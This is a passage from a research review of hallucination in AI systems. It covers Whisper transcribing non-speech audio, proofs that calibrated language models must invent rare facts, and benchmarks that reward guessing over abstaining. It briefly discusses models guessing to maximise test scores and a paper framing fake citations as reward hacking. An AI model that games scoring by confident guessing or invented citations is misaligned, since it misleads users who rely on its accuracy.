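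Large-v3's overall rate here is 92%, more than twice the 40.3% in the larger test. The sounds and the software settings both differed, and settings alone can change the result considerably, as three tests of large-v3 on the same 8,732 recordings of city sounds show. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reported 76%. It discarded the text whenever Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contained no speech was above 60%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reported 96%, because it discarded the text only if Whisper's confidence in its transcript was also low. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any text and reported 99.97%.

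### How 1% and 40% can both be correct

The 1% is the share of transcripts with invented text when the clips contain speech. The 40% is the share of clips for which Whisper produces text when they contain none. Someone running a transcription service needs both figures, as well as the share $q$ of clips without speech:

$$\text{overall rate}=q\times 40.3\%+(1-q)\times 1.2\%$$

If one clip in 20 has no speech, about 3.2% of all transcripts are faulty, and those clips produce nearly two thirds of the faulty ones.

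How researchers prepare the recordings can therefore determine what they find. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted a failure when the transcript contained a long repetition, or words where a voice detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.7% for AudioSet, which consists of untrimmed YouTube clips, 2.9% for recorded meetings, and 0.4% for GigaSpeech, which also uses YouTube, along with podcasts, but cuts each clip to the speech.

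The errors also differ in severity. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55% of the city sounds as "so", and only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens. Most readers would ignore a stray "so", but the inventions in the aphasia study were often whole sentences.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is that subtitles on the internet often don't match the sound. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the training data paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text, much like the mismatched sentence pairs that caused hallucinations in translation. The invented phrases fit this explanation. Whisper sometimes transcribed sounds without speech as "subtitles by the amara org community". Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, found an invented sentence in 4 of 16 interview transcripts, and one of these was a subtitle credit with a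 real person's name. But this evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers compared versions of Whisper trained with and without the mismatched subtitles.

Another possible cause is a shortage of training recordings with empty transcripts. Adding such recordings usually reduces the errors, as the retraining experiments below show. But this doesn't show whether the errors came from a lack of silent examples or from bad subtitles, because pairing noise with an empty transcript would help in either case.

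The decoder may also contribute by relying on its own earlier output. Wang and colleagues compared Whisper with Conformer-CTC, which predicts text from the sound without feeding earlier words back in. Conformer-CTC produced text for only 13.5% of the city sounds, though its training data also differed from Whisper's. The researchers also tested Whisper with some of its decoder's attention heads switched off. These heads determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Switching off 3 of the 20 heads in each layer reduced the share of city sounds for which Whisper produced text from 99.97% to 24.1%.

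The encoder is also involved. Aparin and colleagues could predict moderately well from its internal values whether a sound would lead to invented text, and changing those values reduced how often this happened. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of two other speech recognizers depended heavily on the encoder's last stage. It describes a failure there as a precondition for invented text, but not its full cause.

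If the decoder tends to favor fluent text over silence, a more thorough search for a likely transcript could increase errors. When Barański and colleagues (2025) added other sounds before or after recorded speech, keeping five candidate transcripts at each step instead of one raised the rate of detected inventions and repetitions from 19.5% to 28.2%.

To examine the 30-second windows, they also took 80 clips of speech, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added sounds of different lengths. One second of added sound caused errors in 0.3% of cases, ten seconds in 11.9% and 30 seconds in 44.5%. The rate rose noticeably once a recording exceeded 30 seconds, when Whisper has to divide it and apply extra rules. Dividing recordings and applying extra rules can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper also produced text for sounds that contained no speech and fit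 in a single window. It did so for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of 30-second clips.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech, which leaves the model unchanged. In the 2025 experiments by Barański and colleagues, a good voice detector reduced the rate of detected errors from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. But such detectors also make mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, version 5 of the same detector correctly classified only 61% of the clips in one collection of noises.

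Retraining a model to output nothing for non-speech audio can ruin its transcription of speech. When Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, its hallucination rate on city sounds fell to 0.01%, but its word error rate on speech rose to 100%. Training only the three heads they had identified worked much better. It lowered the hallucination rate to 15.5% and raised the word error rate on clearly read audiobooks only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

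Zolkepli found a similar problem in a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio. The model produced words for only 9.3% of non-musical sounds, but it recognized just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. To prevent this, Zolkepli also trained large-v3 on recordings of synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included these recordings. Adding the recordings reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

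After retraining, the best of these models produced words for one of the 42 clips of room noise, down from 26. On 4,421 other recordings without speech, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The initial rate was so high because Zolkepli had found these recordings by searching for Whisper's failures. The model recognized 83% of the spoken phrases, up from 70%, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

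Other researchers altered the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without retraining it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared decoder activations for sounds that led to invented text and sounds that didn't. They identified a few directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed those directions from each activation $h$:

$$h'=h-\alpha(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of them to remove. They applied this only when Whisper gave at least a 5% probability that the clip contained no speech. The rate on city sounds fell from 76.1% to 2.7%, but the altered model also rejected 2.9% of clips of clearly read speech as empty. Averaged over three collections of sounds, the altered model's rate was 4.1%, slightly lower than the 5.2% for a system with a separate voice detector. But the system with the detector rejected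 no speech and had a much lower word error rate, so it was probably the better choice.

Aparin and colleagues altered the encoder's activations and reduced the rate for a mixture of sounds from 86.9% to 27.3%. But the change made transcription of Chinese much worse, raising the character error rate on one test from 9.3% to 59.9%. They suspect this was partly because they had not used Chinese speech to train the tool that altered the activations.

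Another approach is to train a model to recognize when a signal is unreliable. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for whispered speech, with a system based on Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio rather than OpenAI's Whisper. The vocal folds don't vibrate during whispering, so whispered speech has no pitch and can resemble noise. The system has an extra network trained to predict the pitch at each moment, and it treats large prediction errors as a sign of uncertainty. The decoder can then give uncertain moments less weight.

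On 1,000 clips of noise or barely audible speech, this system produced text for 4.5%, compared with 35.5% for Qwen2-Audio with ordinary fine-tuning. It also transcribed normal speech more accurately. However, its training included 200 hours of noise, and the group tested its components separately only on whispered speech. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from recognizing uncertainty.

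The starting rates and word error rates in this table depend on each group's settings, so the useful comparison is within a row:

| Remedy | Text for non-speech audio, before | After | Word error rate on clearly read English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Retraining with noise and spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9% | 47.8% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
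| Altering decoder activations (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Altering encoder activations (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% | 27.3% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Recognizing uncertain signals (Xu and colleagues, 2026) | 35.5% | 4.5% | not reported | 1.9% |

### Newer and larger models

Koenecke and colleagues believed in early 2024 that these inventions were specific to OpenAI, but later tests found them in other companies' models. On the 1,000 difficult clips used by Xu and colleagues (2026), the recent recognizers Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2%, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. In *HALAS*, 23.8% of transcripts from Whisper large-v3 contained inventions, compared with about 34% for Nvidia's Canary-1B and Parakeet. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose clips on which the seven models disagreed most.

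Making Whisper larger has not reliably reduced invented text. In the tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the small version produced text for 12% of the city sounds and large-v3 for 76%. Aparin and colleagues also found higher rates for large-v3 on two collections of sounds, but a lower rate on a third. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that larger speech models produce more invented text because they have learned more strongly which words tend to follow which.

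### Whether the errors can be removed

The retraining results are strong evidence that neural models need not keep making gross errors of this kind. After training on 105 hours of non-speech audio, compared with the original 680,000 hours of training data, Whisper went from failing on nearly every city sound to failing on about one in six. Much of the original failure therefore came from how OpenAI had trained the model.

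Removing the errors completely without causing others is harder. Some invented text remained in every experiment that changed the model, and some changes made the model omit words that people had said. Because an empty transcript is a form of abstention, a model can always produce less invented text by transcribing less speech.

A lower rate on noise also doesn't show that a model invents fewer sentences when people are speaking. Wang and colleagues counted inventions only in clips without speech, as did Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala. The best evidence of improvement on clips with speech comes from the test that Koenecke and colleagues repeated in December 2023. OpenAI's update had fixed 175 of the 187 known failures, and the researchers found one new invention in a random sample of 250 clips from the original set.

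## Questions of fact: the proofs that some errors must occur, and the reward for guessing

Unlike a transcription model, which has a recording to work from, a model that answers a factual question from memory has only what it learned in training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear in the training data once or not at all and can't be worked out from the rest of it. Computer scientists have proved that a model whose probabilities match real text must get some of these facts wrong, and they have estimated how many. The proofs apply to models that have had only pre-training. Some of the same researchers argue that the errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

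### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. One of its examples is what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn a rule for deciding whether 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two together.

Suppose the training data contain a million statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 200,000 of the statements appear only once. The missing mass is the chance that the next birthday statement someone writes is absent from the data. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it. If the million statements are put in random order, there is a 20% chance that the last one is among the 200,000 and so doesn't repeat any statement before it. The next statement someone writes comes after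 a million statements instead of 999,999, which barely changes the chance that it is new, so the missing mass is also about 20%.

The theorem also needs a definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to generated text by grouping statements to which a model gives similar probabilities. They call the model calibrated if it generates statements from each group about as often as statements from that group occur in real text.

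If 20% of new birthday statements are absent from the training data, about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will be too. Nothing in the training data indicates the right dates for these statements, so about 364 in 365 of them will be false, giving an overall error rate of about 19.9% (0.2 × 364/365). A model that only repeated statements from its training data would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated, because it would assign 100% probability to statements that make up only 80% of new birthday statements.

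In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\hat m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\hat m$ is the share of the $n$ facts in the training data that appear exactly once, $F$ is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and $H$ is the number of plausible false ones. The last term accounts for random error in estimating the missing mass and is tiny for large $n$.

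The third term matters more. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.2 gives a negative number, so the formula guarantees nothing about birthdays, although the reasoning behind it still applies. The formula works better for facts with very many false versions, such as who ate what, where and when. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of such statements appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of those it generates.

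The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so relaxing them should not reduce the errors. The crucial assumption is that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala show that this assumption can be loosened somewhat. But it would not hold if many people ate the same lunch every day, because a model could then learn their habits and make fewer errors.

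### From judging text to generating it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a more general result that also accounts for prompts and for answers like "I don't know". They compare generating a valid text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid, and show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging must also generate errors. OpenAI, where most of the group worked, released a first version of the paper in September 2025.

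In a small example, a source states the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often, and the training data cover 80 of them. There are 36,500 plausible statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 false. A calibrated model gives each of the 80 birthdays in the training data a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people, so each gets 1/36,500.

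The model now takes a test in which half the items are real statements from the source and half are false statements picked at random. It accepts a statement as valid if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/36,400, or one divided by the number of possible false statements. It therefore accepts the 80 birthdays in its training data and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the other 20 people. Those 20 birthdays make up 20% of the real items and 10% of the whole test, so its judging error is 10%.

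The theorem connects this judging error to the rate at which the model generates false statements:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

$|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false texts. Their ratio allows for lucky guesses and is 0.3% here. $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the cutoff and how often real text falls above it. In the example both figures are 80%, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the true rate is 19.9%.

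The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes separately:

- **Accepting a false text.** The model gives this text a probability above $1/|E|$, while the text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.
- **Rejecting a valid text.** If a share $b$ of real text falls below the cutoff, these mistakes make up $b/2$ of the test. A calibrated model also generates texts below the cutoff with a probability of about $b$, give or take $\delta$. The valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be false.

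Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the training loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

The training loss penalizes nonsense only weakly, and it rewards a model for giving some probability to facts it has not seen. A model that gave zero probability to birthdays missing from its training data would have an infinite loss as soon as one of them appeared in new text.

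Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to prove a new bound for facts seen once. With $N$ training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, and $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. Unlike the 2024 formula, this one works for birthdays, because with 364 wrong dates the second term is only 0.5%. If $s$ is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a calibrated model's error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to 7.7%, because the third term is larger. The group also describes a calibrated method whose error rate with 100 million examples would be at most 20.1%, so nobody could raise the 18.0% bound much.

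Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't prevent these errors. The theorem treats such replies as valid, but a calibrated model learns to give them as often as the source does. If the source answers 90% of birthday questions, the model will also answer 90%, including questions about people who weren't in its training data. To avoid errors, it would have to abstain on the questions it can't answer, and imitating the source doesn't teach it which those are.

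### Whether errors must exist and how common they must be

A model that provably must make some errors may still make them too rarely for anyone to notice. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate the question of whether errors must occur from the question of how often they occur. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they assume, as Kalai and Vempala do, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

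Suppose there are at most $K$ true statements, and $|U|$ statements that the model has not seen. Any unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most $K/|U|$. A model that gives some probability to even one unseen statement will therefore give some probability to a falsehood, with a probability of at least $1-K/|U|$. This holds however well or badly the model is calibrated, and a model can avoid it only by producing no new statements.

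How often it errs depends on how often it innovates. Das and Srivastava prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, the share of false outputs is at least

$$\text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

With a million true statements, a billion unseen ones and $\eta=0.01$, at least 90% of the model's new statements are false. If 5% of its outputs are new, at least 4.5% of all its outputs are false.

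They also derive a bound from the missing mass. Without an additional assumption about probabilities, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds stops guaranteeing any errors once the training data are large enough, which left open the possibility that more data could eliminate them. The new bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data, but it is very weak because it divides the missing mass by $K+1$. With the same figures and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 1 in 10 million. The bound therefore shows that some errors must occur under these assumptions, but gives almost no information about how common they must be. More data can still reduce the errors by shrinking the missing mass.

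In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source could contain, so a true statement that never appears in the source counts as an error. Das and Srivastava tried a looser definition in a small experiment. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. A person and four language models then judged whether each new output could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share of new outputs. But the experiment tested whether the text looked like a review, not whether it was true, and its models were far simpler than modern language models.

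### Where the proofs don't apply

A system can avoid these errors by abstaining. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, and the 2025 paper describes a system that would never hallucinate. It would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucinations are inherent only in calibrated models that answer instead of abstaining, though Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, presents the paper as OpenAI's admission that they are inherent in the statistical design of language models.

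Looking things up can also supply facts that were missing from the training data, so the missing mass of that data no longer sets a minimum error rate for a system with search. Errors still occur, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on a difficult test.

The missing mass also does not explain errors on facts that appear often. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so $s$ is close to zero and the bound does not guarantee any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest. Invented references to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers advertise their work in many places, so most references should appear more than once, yet chatbots have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because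 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Simple sums and letter counts follow rules, so they are not arbitrary facts. Yet in ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word in the question has only one. The model receives the word as a few tokens instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and got the right answer.

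The inequality about judging validity does cover such cases, because a model can misjudge validity for many reasons. One is that its design can't represent the rule. A model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time if "he" and "she" are equally common. But predicting an error rate from the inequality requires first finding the model's judging error. The training data supply an estimate of that error for facts seen once, but not for arithmetic or citations.

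### The reward for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. However unsure the model is, some answer has a better expected score than abstaining.

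They checked ten prominent tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the grading instructions might still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fairly helpful answer with factual errors. Developers use scores on tests like these to choose between versions of a model, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

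OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA illustrate the problem:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%.

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini and got somewhat different figures. With no instructions about guessing, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When they told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 6. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining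 on questions it would have got wrong. With the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, so its earlier lead over GPT-5-mini in accuracy came from guessing more often.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before answering. If a model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

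$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, so the model should answer. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the expected score is −1, so it should abstain.

Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results gives the following scores per 100 questions:

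| Required confidence $t$ | Penalty per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

With any penalty above about 0.04 points for a wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models score lower than a model that never answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody told them about a penalty when they answered.

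Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it or have done it. The proposal is new mainly in stating the penalty to the model and in changing the most popular tests instead of adding specialist ones. An unstated penalty would be arbitrary, since a wrong guess about an acronym does much less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the penalty is stated in the question, a good model can guess freely when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large.

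### Objections

Penalties could make models too cautious. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that always replied "I don't know" would be of little use. The scoring rule partly addresses this problem. Such a model would score zero, and any model with accurate confidence would do better by answering only when its confidence exceeded $t$. With a high $t$, however, a model could refuse to answer almost everything and lose very little.

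Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that training itself teaches models to always guess, because next-word training rewards right guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. The conclusion fits the proofs, but the description of training is too simple. The training loss does penalize a model for giving the actual next word a low probability, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates accurately represents its lack of information. The false statement appears when the decoding rule picks one of the dates.

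Santosh Vempala, an author of both sets of proofs, told IBM that changing pre-training to favor "I don't know" could have undesirable side effects. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, instead blames reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. If he is right, changing public tests would help only if developers also changed their training rewards.

Another difficulty is that the argument combines two causes of error. A model may lack the fact, or it may have learned that guessing is rewarded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally. The SimpleQA comparison doesn't separate them either, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. It shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates, but not that accuracy tests caused o4-mini's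 errors.

Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model might follow a stated penalty perfectly in tests and still guess too often when users don't state one.

### Do stated penalties change what models do?

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four frontier models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether a new scoring rule would favor a simple method for reducing errors. The method has a model answer each question twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. These are the average scores per question:

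| Model | Accuracy: one answer | Accuracy: with comparison | Stated penalty of 1: one answer | Stated penalty of 1: with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The comparison method reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty for errors, the method raised every score. It also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 with an unstated penalty of 1, so the penalty did not have to be stated for the method to score better. Stating the penalty also helped without any comparison of answers, raising GPT-5's score for a single answer from 0.05 to 0.18.

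All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, each would still have scored higher by never answering. The experiment supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile. It doesn't test whether developers would respond to new leaderboards by building models that make fewer errors.

Other tests have found even weaker responses to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 medical questions under five penalties, and none abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. Some models did abstain on GPQA, a set of harder, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 21% of them when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their scores fell far below zero. Telling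 them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain didn't help.

Models may have useful information about their own uncertainty and still fail to apply the stated rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted when it would abstain. When no threshold was stated, it behaved as if it needed to be about 77% confident to answer. A model that always used this threshold would answer too often when the penalty for errors was severe and too rarely when it was mild.

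*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this in more detail on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using the prompt wording proposed by Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

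The models seem to have reacted to the suggestion that they could abstain and ignored the threshold, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the scoring rule. Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Larger models may do better. Two models with 14 billion parameters responded much more strongly to a stated probability, though even they barely changed how often they abstained on questions of their own.

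A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was right, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded $t$. At a threshold of 0.5, this method kept answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. It clearly outscored the instruction to answer or abstain. But the conversion didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than never answering.

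### Training with penalties

Developers can also build the scoring rule into post-training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives a model some credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. This result supports the incentive argument more directly than the SimpleQA comparison does, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the effect.

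The size of the reward must be chosen carefully. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how this kind of training can collapse, leaving a model that always abstains. It no longer gives wrong answers, but it also gives no right ones, so it can't learn when answering would earn more reward.

Moon tried to teach one 7-billion-parameter model to follow different thresholds, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at lower thresholds, but it answered 31% at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3. Training on four thresholds largely fixed the ordering, and the model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.75, which was not among the four, it still scored no better than a model that never answered.

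The model trained on two thresholds also lost most of its learned caution when the prompt changed slightly. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

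## Facts and citations in current models: what size, search and reasoning change

Models that search the web or reason before answering rarely get a fact wrong on some tests. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family's error rate can be as low as about 1% even without search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as a reason to build a harder test, on which models from the same family had error rates of 65% to 85% without search.

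### Questions that require sources

The test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Good answers often require obscure details. Half the questions about papers come from ones with 5 to 30 citations, and half from ones with more than 1,000. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

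After the model answers, a second language model uses the conversation to write a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual statement.

A judge model then checks the answers. It first extracts claims that pair a statement with a source. For each claim it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the statement. A claim that fails on either point counts as a hallucination, and the rate is

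$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}.$$

In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real and the citation was correct, but SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

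In the instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if the year or page number is wrong, and a statement fails if the source supports only part of it. The rates therefore include small mistakes as well as gross errors. Admissions of uncertainty and claims whose sources the judge couldn't open don't count as hallucinations.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so Fan and colleagues counted whole responses rather than individual claims. They counted a response as wrong if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function in a real software package. The average over the four subjects therefore combines three rates per claim with one rate per response.

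To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about academic papers. The judge's labels matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of the sources but 87.9% of the statements. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the statements. An error rate for statements could therefore be off by several percentage points, though this matters less when the models being compared have very different error rates.

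### Model size and reasoning

These are the hallucination rates for some of the models:

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
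| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

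Larger models of the same generation made fewer errors. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, the average error rate fell from 85% to 72%. Most of this improvement was in law and programming. On academic papers and medical guidelines, even GPT-5 got more than nine claims in ten wrong. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, did better in every subject, although the two models may differ in many ways besides size.

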